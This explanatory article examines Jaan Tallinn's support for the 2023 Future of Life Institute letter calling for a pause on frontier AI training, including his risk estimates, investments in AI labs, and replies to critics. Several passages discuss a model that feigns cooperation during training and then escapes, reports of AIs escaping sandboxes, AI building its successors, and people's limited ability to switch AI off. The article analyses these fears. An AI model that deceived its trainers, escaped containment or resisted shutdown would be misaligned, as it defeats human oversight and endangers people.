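# Jaan Tallinn's support for the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training

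## What did the letter ask for, and what part did Tallinn play in it?

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build Skype and later became a prominent funder of work on the dangers of AI. In March 2023 he signed "Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter". The letter, from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit he had co-founded, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Tallinn defended the letter in interviews while he held a stake in Anthropic, one of the few companies then able to do the training he wanted stopped. The pause did not happen, and Tallinn has continued to call for one. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told the BBC in December 2026 that "that process needs to stop".

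### From Skype to the Future of Life Institute

Tallinn, born in 1972, studied theoretical physics and then wrote peer-to-peer software, which passes data directly between users' computers. He worked first on the file-sharing program Kazaa and then on Skype. The World Economic Forum's profile *Jaan Tallinn* describes him as a "founding engineer", while FLI lists him as a co-founder of Skype. eBay bought the company in 2005, though Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) dates the sale that made his fortune to 2009.

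Near the end of his Skype career, Tallinn came across the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and warned early on that AI could destroy humanity. In March 2009 the two talked for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport, according to Semafor. Tallinn described the meeting, and much else in this history, when Nathan Labenz interviewed him for The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Pausing the AI Revolution?*. The interview was recorded around 12 April 2023, based on Labenz's count of the days since GPT-4's release. Tallinn said that he had looked for flaws in Yudkowsky's arguments and found none.

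Tallinn sent Yudkowsky's group some money, but he thought it more useful to repeat the arguments himself to people who would listen more readily to someone well known. This led him to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price. In 2014 he founded FLI with the physicist Max Tegmark and three others. FLI campaigns on large-scale risks from technology and had used open letters before the 2023 one.

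### Training runs, compute and GPT-4

The letter concerns training, one stage in making an AI model. A computer works through a vast amount of data and gradually adjusts the numbers inside the model until the model predicts the data well. For a language model, this means predicting the next fragment of a text. Training happens before anyone uses the model. Afterwards the developer can copy the numbers and run the model for any number of customers, and each use costs very little compared with training.

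Tallinn told The Cognitive Revolution that the largest training runs were experiments costing several hundred million dollars, which only a handful of organisations could carry out. He added, half joking, that the runs used so much energy that aliens could probably see them from space. A request to stop training therefore applied to few organisations, and they would have had some trouble hiding it if they continued.

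Engineers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the total number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating point operations (FLOP). Dina reports that Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its models of that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations. Compute mattered to the letter because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) needed a way to predict how powerful a model would be. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) calls compute a good proxy and says most researchers agree.

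OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model, in mid-March 2023, two weeks before the letter reached the press. In *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, Perrigo (2023) called it the most powerful AI system ever released. Labenz cited its score on the American bar exam, around the 90th percentile. OpenAI published a long account of the model's risks, but Akhil (2023) complained in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* that the company gave no details of the model itself.

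### What the signatories wanted

The central request in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was for all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tallinn later defended the six-month figure as a test of whether the labs could stop at all.

The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4." In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute responded to the complaint that nobody knew what the phrase meant by suggesting that a pause could cover training runs above some threshold of compute, but it did not name the threshold. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so only OpenAI knew exactly what level labs were being asked not to exceed.

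The signatories asked for a pause that was public, verifiable, and binding on "all key actors", but they did not explain how anyone would verify it. If the labs did not arrange a pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

The letter also asked the labs to use the pause to write, with independent experts, a shared set of safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, which outside experts would then audit. Systems that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That phrase borrows the standard of proof from criminal trials, which is a very high standard for a technology that, according to the letter, its makers could not understand or reliably control. Meanwhile, research should shift to making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy.

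Alongside this the signatories wanted developers to work with policymakers on a list of public measures:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and records of origin, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
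- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

The Future of Life Institute admitted within days that nobody could build all of that in half a year, and presented the pause as a way to gather the political will to do it.

To justify these requests, the drafters asked questions about machine-made propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace humans, and loss of control over civilisation. They also cited a recent OpenAI statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of compute. The signatories agreed and said that point had come. The letter's precedents for stopping were human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them) and eugenics.

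The signatories said they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general, and FLI confirmed in its FAQs that other research and the use of systems already on the market could continue. OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4, start-ups could have kept adapting existing models, and universities could have kept training small ones. When Labenz asked on The Cognitive Revolution who really had to stop, Tallinn accepted a list of OpenAI, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, and Anthropic. Tallinn, who had invested in two of the three, called them "the first tier when it comes to doing the most dangerous experiments".

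### A hurried launch

Tallinn traces the letter to an FLI catch-up call on 21 March 2023. The people on the call had noticed that worry about the AI race was becoming public. The journalist Ezra Klein had compared the labs' work to summoning minds, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari had published an article on language models around the same time. They were also hearing similar fears in private, some from people inside the labs. FLI had experience with open letters, so they decided to try another.

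The letter is dated 22 March, one day after that call. Press coverage began only on 28 and 29 March, and the wording seems to have changed in between. Tallinn recalls several drafts, some with the six-month figure and some without. One early news report quoted a version that asked labs to stop training systems "including the currently-being-trained GPT-5". Those words are missing from the published text, and in April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not training GPT-5. Tallinn told Labenz that the letter would have been much better if the group had spent several weeks on it, but they put speed first.

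The launch also went badly. FLI had sent the letter out under embargo, but somebody shared it on social media early, when the signature form had little protection against pranks. The names of Altman and Bill Gates soon appeared near the top of the list. Anthony Aguirre, another FLI co-founder, confirmed to Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, that both signatures were fake and that FLI had tightened its checks. Altman's name then reappeared, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, drawing on the Guardian, also reports fake signatures for the Chinese president Xi Jinping and for Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who opposed the letter. FLI temporarily stopped displaying new names while it caught up on vetting, and said that it had individually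 verified the names near the top.

This makes the totals hard to interpret. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. Two days later Akhil, writing for FLI, claimed over 30,000. That fits Tallinn's memory that tens of thousands signed in the first few days and that the website struggled to cope. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a PDF made on 5 May, gives 27,565. Akhil's figure probably included names that FLI had not yet checked, while the May figure did not. The web page now shows 31,810. Even 27,565 is far more than the thousand or fewer signatures that Tallinn remembered earlier letters drawing. FLI claims more than 5,000 scientists as signatories of its 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, but he may not have counted those as a letter.

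### Who wrote it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs. Bengio is a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, and Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. According to FLI, the other signatories did not help write the letter and learned of it only when asked to sign.

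That account does not mention Tallinn. Read strictly, it would mean he had no part in the drafting, unless FLI counted a co-founder among its own people. Tallinn says "we" throughout his own account: we had a call, we thought we should draft a letter, we put in six months. This is good evidence that he was in the conversation where the idea arose and that he knew the arguments over the drafts. It does not show that he wrote or changed any sentence, and no public document records what he contributed to the wording. Looking back on the letter that September, The Guardian (2023) credited Tegmark with organising it.

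Tallinn's public role is easier to establish. He is listed twelfth among the prominent signatories in the Future of Life Institute's PDF, directly below Connor Leahy, who heads Conjecture, an AI company Tallinn had invested in. In the following weeks he argued for the letter on Labenz's podcast and to Semafor, and an institute newsletter mentions an interview with the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle.

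### An investor in the labs

By then Tallinn had been investing in AI companies for more than a decade. His first was DeepMind, which was founded in London in 2010. He invested after approaching its co-founder Demis Hassabis at a conference, and later joined the board. Google bought the company in 2014. By 2023 he had made about 180 investments, around half a dozen of them in companies doing fundamental AI research. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he chose those few for influence, not profit. He kept his stakes small enough to avoid speeding the companies up but large enough to have a voice.

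"I want to displace money that doesn't care," Tallinn told Semafor. If an AI company is going to raise money anyway, every share he buys would otherwise go to an indifferent investor. Because he was investing his own money and had no boss, he could also promise founders that he could walk away from profits if they came to think a project was unsafe, a promise venture capital funds could not easily match.

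This reasoning is harder to apply to Anthropic. Former OpenAI staff started the company, partly because they thought OpenAI cared too little about safety, according to Semafor's sources. Tallinn got in touch as soon as he heard that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was leaving OpenAI. He then led the company's first large funding round, of $124 million, which Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May 2021. The other investors included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, so Anthropic might well have raised the money without him. Still, it is odd to say that Tallinn was displacing other people's money when he led the round, and Anthropic said the funds were for "computationally-intensive research to develop large-scale AI systems". Tallinn acknowledged the problem, telling Semafor that a lab focused on safety was a great thing to have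 but that "this is proliferation", since it added a competitor and perhaps sped up the race.

Tallinn argued that Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, should take a seat on Anthropic's board instead of him. He trusted Muehlhauser to represent his worries. By April 2023 Tallinn was a board observer, a role that normally lets a person attend meetings without a vote. When Labenz asked about a leaked document that described Anthropic as planning to raise about $5 billion and train a far larger model, Tallinn would not comment on its accuracy, citing his two roles.

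Later that month he told Semafor that "Plan A failed". He said people in the labs were worried in private but in public tried to avoid any step that would address the problem.

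## Why did he want training to stop, and what was a six-month pause meant to achieve?

In spring 2023, Tallinn worried more about the training runs than about what customers might do with the finished models. He gave his fullest explanation in the April interview with The Cognitive Revolution.

### Summon and tame

Tallinn reasons that humans, rather than chimpanzees, decide the future of the planet because humans are more capable. He thinks AI will probably keep improving after it reaches human level, so humans stand to lose that position. He expects AI to be very competent and probably not conscious, and he thinks competence alone would be enough to take control away from us. He rejects a friendlier story, which he says is common in Asia, in which a clever enough machine becomes conscious and society welcomes it as a new kind of person.

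Yudkowsky was already arguing along these lines in 2009. Since then engineers had changed how they build AI, mostly for the worse, Tallinn thought. In the 1980s programmers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and writing their rules into the machine, so a person could read why it reached a decision. Supervised learning came next, in which people label examples and the machine finds its own way of telling them apart. The language models of 2023 learn mostly from huge amounts of unlabelled text. With each change the machines became more capable and harder to understand.

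Tallinn calls the latest method "summon and tame". The developer carries out a training run without knowing exactly what abilities will come out of it, then tries to correct the result. The correction is mainly reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training pushes it towards the kind they preferred. Tallinn thinks this works while the model is weak. In *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast*, Chace, one of the podcast's hosts, reports that Tallinn fears a run will soon produce a model nobody can tame. Tallinn wants to stop the training because delaying the release of such a model would not help much once the dangerous model already existed.

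Taming might fail because developers can see what a model does but not what it is aiming at, so they select it by its behaviour. Many different sets of motives would produce the same good behaviour, and Tallinn thinks training picks one of them more or less at random. He compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who reproduced, but it gave them habits that happened to lead to offspring in their surroundings, not an understanding of what they were being selected for. The same habits serve reproduction much less well in modern surroundings. A model could likewise behave well throughout training and then act quite differently in situations its training never covered.

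Tallinn most fears a model that realises it is in training and pretends to cooperate until it can escape. He cited no example of this in 2023. Three years later, on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold, he said that AIs had escaped their sandboxes several times. That supports part of his worry, though a system can escape a sandbox without having hidden its motives during training.

When Labenz asked which threshold worried him, Tallinn named AI's ability to develop AI. Anyone who delegates a task gives up some control over the outcome, and he saw the labs rushing to delegate this one. Once a model can build AI better than any human researcher, the most capable systems will be built without human help, and perhaps without consulting humans at all. The notes to London Futurists' *The AI suicide race, with Jaan Tallinn* describe the same possibility as GPT-5 building GPT-6.

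He distinguished this from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of using one model to hold another to written principles, because in that method the AI constrains other AIs rather than designing the next generation. He also gave little weight to Labenz's suggestion that language models are a lucky form of AI because they run slowly. He said the human brain proves that this kind of thinking can run more efficiently, and that the systems language models go on to build might not be language models.

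Tallinn acknowledged that he could be wrong about the timing. Researchers had long had an abstract argument that they were accelerating towards a cliff, and he said they now seemed to be seeing its shape through the fog. They might be mistaken, and progress might level off until somebody found a new method, but he thought it more likely than not that what they were seeing was real.

### One to fifty per cent

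When Labenz asked for odds, Tallinn put the risk of a "life ending disaster" at between 1 and 50% for every tenfold increase in the compute that labs put into these experiments, and said each increase was taking 6 to 18 months. He took the geometric mean of that range, about 7%, and said the world could probably manage another five or six tenfold increases before it ran out of compute, by which time "we are more likely dead than not".

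The geometric mean is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, here √(0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 0.07. It is a reasonable midpoint for such a wide range, since 7 is about seven times 1 and 50 is about seven times 7. But the conclusion does not follow from it. If every step carries a risk *p*, the chance of getting through *n* steps is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of disaster somewhere along the way is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

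| Risk per tenfold step | After 5 steps | After 6 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 6% | 10% |
| 7% | 30% | 35% | 52% |
| 12.5% | 49% | 55% | 74% |
| 50% | 97% | 98% | 99.9% |

If each step carries a 7% risk of disaster, the total risk is 30 to 35% after five or six steps and doesn't pass 50% until the tenth. Tallinn's claim that death is more likely than not after five or six steps requires a risk of about 11 to 13% per step.

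Tallinn's conclusion could still hold if the risk at each step were a fresh draw from a range of 1 to 50%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, though he did not make this argument. The average of that spread is about 12.5%, well above the geometric mean, because the high values pull it up. Six steps at 12.5% take the total past one half. If the risk is instead one fixed but unknown number, surviving the early steps is evidence that it is low, so the chance of disaster is about 43% after six steps and passes one half at the ninth. Tallinn might also think that the risk grows as models become more capable, which would fit what he says about taming, but he gave the same range for every generation.

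I doubt the slip matters much to the case for stopping.

If the 7% risk per step is right, there is about a one-in-three chance that everyone dies within five or six steps, which would take roughly three to nine years at the pace Tallinn gave. That is reason enough to stop. Even 1% per step adds up to about 6% over six steps. The argument depends on his range, which is a judgement he did not derive from anything. His pessimism does not seem to have come from this calculation. Earlier in the same interview, he had said that if the world could not constrain and slow the large experiments "then we're just going to die", and called that a fairly confident prediction.

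Labenz then asked whether humanity had just survived a 7% chance of extinction when OpenAI trained GPT-4. Tallinn said he wanted to answer no, but that hindsight was now influencing his judgment. Given what he knew before the training run, he thought it would have been unreasonable to put the risk below 1%.

He accepted that some risk was unavoidable, since a comet could end the world during the call. But he thought the differences between labs were small compared with the risk they were all taking. He said Anthropic had much more of a safety culture than DeepMind, but that this still did not justify "risking everything". He has since become more reluctant to put a number on the risk, for fear of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. In April 2026 he told Manifold only that humanity would be about 80% doomed if he gave up working on the problem and spent his time dancing.

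### What six months could buy

Six months is a strangely short pause compared with these numbers. At the pace Tallinn gave, it is between a third and all of the time a tenfold step takes, and it would delay the next step without cancelling any. His reasons for the pause must therefore have been mostly about what it would change among the people involved.

One of them was common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A hundred researchers might each think the race has become too fast but stay silent because each suspects that few others agree. A public list of names would help them in a way that a secret poll would not, because each person who signs can see the others and knows that the others can see them. Tallinn said FLI hoped the letter would create this common knowledge among people who had been voicing their fears in private.

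The Future of Life Institute's selection of prominent signatories includes three research scientists from DeepMind, one of them a co-founder of the institute, and nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. Worried employees at those two companies would have found few colleagues among the signatories.

Tallinn's second complaint, he told Labenz, was that the labs had said many sensible things about coordinating and being careful but never said when they would act. He credited the blogger Scott Alexander with noticing this in OpenAI's statement on its plans for advanced AI, which mentioned independent review "at some point". Tallinn was glad that OpenAI had said such things but found the missing date "a little bit suspicious, at least". Without a date, a company can agree to slow down and then delay indefinitely without breaking its word. Tallinn paraphrased the letter's proposal as "how about now?"

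He also wanted a pause in the race between the labs. Anthropic said it trained frontier models because safety researchers needed to study abilities that appear only in the largest models. Tallinn thought this made a lot of sense, but called it a genuine dilemma because he estimated that every such training run also put the whole planet at risk. Labenz pointed out that the reasoning depends on what competitors do, since researchers could study existing models if no other lab were going to train a more powerful one. Tallinn agreed that race pressure was one explanation that fitted the evidence.

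Tallinn told Manifold in 2026 that a company that slows down alone only drops out of the race while the others carry on. Hassabis had once planned for DeepMind to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the extra time to work on safety, but the plan failed once OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI were all close behind. In theory, a pause that covers everyone avoids this problem. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its FAQs that it believed the labs themselves would like to pause and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure, though none of the three had said publicly that they wanted to pause. Tallinn called the game-theoretic account of the race the charitable one, the other being that "apocalyptic death cults" were trying to end the world.

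Tallinn expected a pause to bring some benefit without any deliberate effort, because people would have had six more months of living with machines that could hold a conversation like a human. He hoped to be "smarter in the autumn than we are in the spring". Researchers would also have plenty to do on existing models. He mentioned researcher Neel Nanda's list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour. He was also interested in work at the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley on testing models' capabilities, and wondered whether labs could run tests at every stage of training, in place of what he called blind runs. If society came to see the experiments as reckless, companies would have a reason to make them more responsible and easier for outsiders to follow.

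Tallinn's hopes for the pause were modest. He said that, realistically, "we're going to be in a better place 6 months from now". When Labenz asked what would make him comfortable with ending the pause, he named no condition that would be enough. For him, it depended on how much risk people were willing to take.

### A proposal that could usefully fail

People kept asking what anyone could achieve in only six months. Tallinn said the figure finally went into the letter because of the argument that a six-month pause would give people "confidence that we can pause". If the labs managed it once, everyone would know they could do it again, and for longer. Labenz compared this with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's argument, in his analysis of the letter, that people who expect to need coordination later should start building it now, even if they get only a little at first.

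The same argument covers failure. Suppose FLI had asked for an indefinite pause and the labs had refused. Everyone could have said that of course nobody would stop forever, and that six months would have been a different matter. The refusal would have revealed very little. A refusal to stop for six months is harder to excuse, so Tallinn preferred to see the smaller request fail. Chace reports the same reasoning from FLI's internal debate: if the leading labs could not agree even to this, they would show that they were caught in a competition they could not control. (He adds a second argument, that China could not catch up in six months.)

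This test has a weakness, because outsiders cannot tell why a lab refuses. A lab might refuse because it cannot stop without losing to its rivals, which would show that the race is out of control. But it might also refuse because it thinks the next model is safe and the letter is wrong. The vague wording of the request gave the labs a third excuse.

In his later account, Tallinn put more weight on what a failed pause would show. He told Manifold in April 2026 that the pause was meant to give society time to react to GPT-4, and that part of the reason for choosing six months was to make it "very legible" that no pause is feasible without government intervention. In April 2023 he had described the six-month figure as a test of whether a pause was possible at all, and did not mention government in that answer. The two accounts are compatible, since the letter already named governments as the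 fallback and he told Labenz that he had hopes of regulation. But by 2026 he knew the result of the test, which may have affected how he remembered its purpose.

### A pause or a conversation?

Some people read the letter as an attempt to shift the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in public without ridicule. On this reading, the real aim was to get people talking about the danger, and the proposed pause was a way to do that.

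The best support for it comes from Tegmark. In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, Albergotti (2023) asked him that September what he had been trying to accomplish. Tegmark said that many people were anxious but feared being branded "Luddite scaremongers", that his key goal was to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and that he had never expected an immediate pause. By then six months had passed without a pause, so this was also the most comfortable answer to give. On a podcast recorded hours before the letter's release, he had presented a coordinated global pause as the only chance to make the necessary changes, though he could have badly wanted a pause without expecting one.

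Tallinn did not describe the letter in these terms in the April interview. (The Future of Life Institute's *Special* episode on the pause, from July 2023, is a reissue of the same conversation.) His closest point was about common knowledge, which differs a little from Tegmark's point. Tegmark described people who kept quiet because they feared ridicule, while Tallinn described people who did not know how many others agreed with them. In practice, one letter might address both problems.

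Tallinn did not think in 2023 that AI safety was still a taboo subject. He had already said in 2018 that the Overton window "now firmly includes at least some version of AI safety". But he added in the same conversation that respectable discussion still went no further than unemployment, and that he wanted to push it further. These remarks therefore do not rule out that he saw the letter partly as another push.

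What he and FLI said at the time is stronger evidence. Chace reports that FLI had switched from calling for debate to calling for an immediate pause. The notes to the London Futurists episode include as a topic a 2015 AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, which at first looked like a massive success but had little lasting effect. People who had been through that had some reason to want more than another discussion. In its FAQs, two days after the first wave of press coverage, FLI described its "central hope" as a pause in which the companies racing each other would coordinate on how to proceed more safely.

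Tallinn also thought that a pause might happen. Three weeks after the launch, he told Labenz that the letter could still set one off, with "double digit uncertainties both ways", meaning a chance between 10 and 90%. He may have been less hopeful than he sounded, because he had just said that he was choosing his words to avoid a self-fulfilling prophecy.

According to Chace, Tallinn acknowledged on the London Futurists podcast that he wanted a pause longer than six months, perhaps an indefinite one, and accepted that six months would probably not be enough to make language models provably safe. The wording is Chace's, but it fits Tallinn's estimate that every tenfold step carries a 1 to 50% chance of killing everyone. If that estimate is right, waiting six months would hardly make the next step safer.

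## How did he answer critics who called the pause unrealistic or harmful?

### Could anyone enforce it?

In April 2023, Andrew Ng, founder of the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, and Yann LeCun of Meta publicly discussed why they opposed the letter. Ng said nobody could implement a pause because companies and countries were competing to create something of great value. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023), a letter to his readers, he called the pause "unworkable" unless governments intervened, and argued that their intervention would do even more damage to competition and innovation. LeCun said he was "all for regulating products that get in the hands of people" but saw no point in regulating research and development, VentureBeat reported.

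Tallinn accepted part of this criticism, since he also doubted the labs would stop without government help. When Labenz asked him on The Cognitive Revolution whether he had any hope of regulation, he compared training a model to making a nuclear weapon. Enriching uranium takes a great deal of energy and is hard to hide, but the enriched material is much harder to track. Similarly, a large training run happens in one of a few places that governments can see, while the finished model is a file that people can copy. He therefore wanted governments to intervene at the training stage by controlling compute. He said people in the labs thought along similar lines, and that American export controls on chips for China had already made the problem easier, though far from solved. He also discussed with London Futurists how a $100 million project becomes even harder when it is illegal.

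A year later, on Manifold, he gave what he called a high-level sketch of how hardware might help. Labs would train frontier models only in certified data centres, on chips that needed a steady supply of digitally signed codes to keep running. Whoever issued the codes could stop the chips by withholding them. He took the idea from synthetic biology, in which scientists make an engineered organism depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature.

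This was a fairly strong answer in 2023 to the charge that a pause was impractical. By Tallinn's count, only three companies were doing the most dangerous training, so governments had few to watch. The comparison with uranium is weaker in one respect, because highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, while the chips that train a model can also run it for customers. An inspector therefore has to know what a data centre is computing as well as where it is. That has become harder as the industry has grown. In April 2026 Tallinn said on Manifold that he believed about half the world's compute now served AI, and the host, Steve Hsu, said that auditing what runs in the data centres is not easy.

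Specialists who debated a pause later in 2023 agreed on roughly Tallinn's method, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Governments would monitor advanced chips at home and ban their export to countries that refused to take part. The specialists still disagreed about whether this could work. The method also doesn't address Ng's other complaint, that government control would do more harm than good. Tallinn thinks the harm is worth accepting because everyone's life is at stake, which Ng doesn't believe.

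### What about China?

Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief who had invested in Anthropic alongside Tallinn, feared that America would lose its lead. He said that he opposed a six-month pause "because it will simply benefit China", Fortune (2023) reported. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google that spring to warn about the technology, objected that a pause would make the world no safer. He told NPR that "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here", according to Fortune (2023).

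Tallinn replied to Labenz that China did not seem to be in the race, or at least not as intensely as the American labs were racing each other. He also said the Chinese seemed much less keen on "pulling a Bing", by which he meant releasing an uncontrolled chatbot to the public, as Microsoft had done that February. A Chinese technology boss who tried it might disappear, he added, saying he was only half joking. Labenz mentioned China's limits on video games, and Tallinn added its restrictions on online teaching.

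That same week, the Chinese government lent his argument some support by publishing draft rules that would require companies to submit generative AI for an official security assessment before offering it to the public (Fortune, 2023). But these rules, like the ones on games and teaching, govern what reaches consumers. Tallinn's fear was about training, which happens before any consumer is involved, and a government can be strict about chatbots while its companies or its army train whatever they like. His evidence shows that Beijing wants control over AI products, but not that it would hold back a training run.

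In Chace's paraphrase, another argument from the Future of Life Institute's internal debate was that China could not plausibly erase the American lead in six months. The institute said the same in its FAQs, and added that nobody "wins" by developing a system that nobody can control.

Judging roughly from later measurements, the claim was probably right, but by a much smaller margin than "implausible" suggests. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. If Chinese labs had kept up their pace through a six-month American pause, an average lead would have shrunk to one month, and the smallest would have disappeared.

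A pause might also have slowed the Chinese labs, because they learn from American models. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on those models, though *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites analysts who said this was not the only explanation for China's progress. To the extent that the accusation is true, Chinese labs would have had less to copy during a pause.

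By 2026 China was clearly racing. That spring CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) goes too far. Front-end coding is only one skill, and in the evaluator's broader text ranking, the American model that Axios names as beaten was one Anthropic had already superseded. Still, the gap was closing, and Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes both countries as continuing to race while voicing concern.

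Tallinn's answer about China applied only to the short term. He told Labenz that over two years or more, international agreements on compute, like those on nuclear weapons, would become increasingly important. He wanted a pause longer than six months, and the 2023 reassurances about China were never enough to support one. In 2026 he told Manifold that international coordination was necessary and that the Chinese "in their words at least" were open to it. He admitted that he did not know what lay behind those words, and called the Chinese government a bit of a joker in the game. Hsu, who had just visited AI researchers in Beijing and Shenzhen, thought they were less worried about superhuman AI than Americans were, but more used to the idea that the state restrains companies.

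### Those who would carry on regardless

Chace wrote after the London Futurists interview that even if the US and China agreed, it is hard to imagine North Korea or Putin's Russia joining them. He said the same of crime syndicates and many billionaires. For now, training needs so many expensive chips that others may be able to detect it, but chips get cheaper, so a ban that works now may not work in ten years.

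In Chace's paraphrase, Tallinn answers that the AI race is a suicide race whatever bad actors do. He adds that even if a mass murderer were on the loose and your family were certain to die, you wouldn't kill them yourself. The comparison works against anyone who says that somebody will build the dangerous system anyway, so it may as well be us. It works less well against Anthropic, whose staff think that a careful lab at the frontier makes deaths from AI less likely. To answer them, Tallinn needs his separate claim that differences in care between labs are small compared with the risk they all take.

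He also argued, more practically, that a pause would give people time either to make AI safe or to work out how to stop others building it once the hardware is cheap. Chace also reports that Tallinn accepted that military action might one day be necessary against an organisation or state that persisted with the wrong kind of lab.

Labenz asked Tallinn to imagine that the labs paused while the chip maker Nvidia kept shipping chips, and to guess how many groups could attempt a project on the scale of GPT-5 five years later. Tallinn said that five years was "a super long time" and gave an estimate for two years instead. He guessed probably a dozen, a figure he was "pulling out of thin air", and thought the number would probably lie between 10 and 100, perhaps closer to 10. Later counts of models can't settle whether he was right, because GPT-5 did not yet exist to define the scale, and because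 he was guessing how many groups could attempt such a project in a world with a pause, not how many would.

He did not think these groups were the immediate danger. He told Labenz that without a pause, one of the big labs would destroy the world first, because training a frontier model in a large data centre is much easier than spreading the work over many small computers. If the pause happened, he would start to worry about hackers stealing a finished model and giving it destructive goals.

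Since then, stealing a model has become less necessary. Some developers release their models for anyone to download, and Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these open models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. A criminal group that could not train a frontier model can therefore get something close to one for free. This undermines any plan that relies on controlling models after training. If anything, it strengthens Tallinn's argument for stopping earlier, because a model that was never trained can't be downloaded, but a pause would not recall the models already in circulation.

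### Is half a year too short, or the danger too distant?

Ng expected human-level AI to take another 30 to 50 years, if it came at all. He said in the April conversation that it was hard to see what a six-month pause could add to the 49 and a half years of work after it. LeCun compared the safety debate to designing seat belts for a car that does not exist. He thought people find a technology's harms by trying it on a small scale and then correct them, as they did with brakes and traffic signals.

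Tallinn knew of no valid arguments for LeCun's confidence, Chace reports. He thought that people who were merely unsure about the timing should be open to a delay, since not knowing when a catastrophe will come is no reason to assume that it is far off. That is right as far as it goes, but it justifies a pause only if the chance of catastrophe soon is large enough to outweigh the cost, and on this the two sides were far apart. (Tallinn has also been a little unfair to LeCun. He told Manifold in 2026 that LeCun used to be "completely dismissive of any risks", yet in the 2023 conversation LeCun had no doubt that machines would match human intelligence within a few decades, and wanted them to have objectives in line with human values.)

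LeCun also argued that machines would not try to dominate people, because that urge belongs to social species and engineers need not build it in. Tallinn told Labenz that events had already refuted the idea that nobody would give an AI bad goals. Within weeks of GPT-4's release, hobbyists were running language models in loops to pursue goals step by step, and one of these projects, ChaosGPT, was deliberately given destructive goals. "A fraction of humanity has a death wish," he said. He conceded that such agents were not yet very competent. ChaosGPT therefore shows that some people are willing to give an AI destructive goals, but it is little evidence of what would happen if they used a stronger model.

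A deeper disagreement was about whether anyone could undo a mistake. The Future of Life Institute had defended the pause by citing the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on limits to recombinant DNA experiments after halting some of them. Ng rejected the comparison because an engineered germ might escape and no government could switch it off, whereas a government can order a company to shut down its servers. He called an AI's escape implausible for decades, perhaps centuries.

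Tallinn answered a similar point three years later, when Hsu asked him why people could not simply turn a dangerous AI off. "We kind of pulled the plug on COVID but like not really," he said. People can turn AI off while it needs them to build and run its infrastructure, but he expects economic pressure to remove them from that work. By then he could also point to models that had escaped their sandboxes. Those escapes fall far short of outwitting all of humanity, but they do not fit well with Ng's estimate of centuries.

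Tallinn hoped the six months would bring interpretability research, capability tests and experience with GPT-4. Labenz suggested two other technical possibilities. One was to train a model from the start on text that people had rated, so that it never became so alien. The other was to start with a small model that researchers could understand and add to it during training. Tallinn replied, "I guarantee that it will not guarantee safety in the long run," but said such methods might lower the risk enough to take "one more step" more responsibly.

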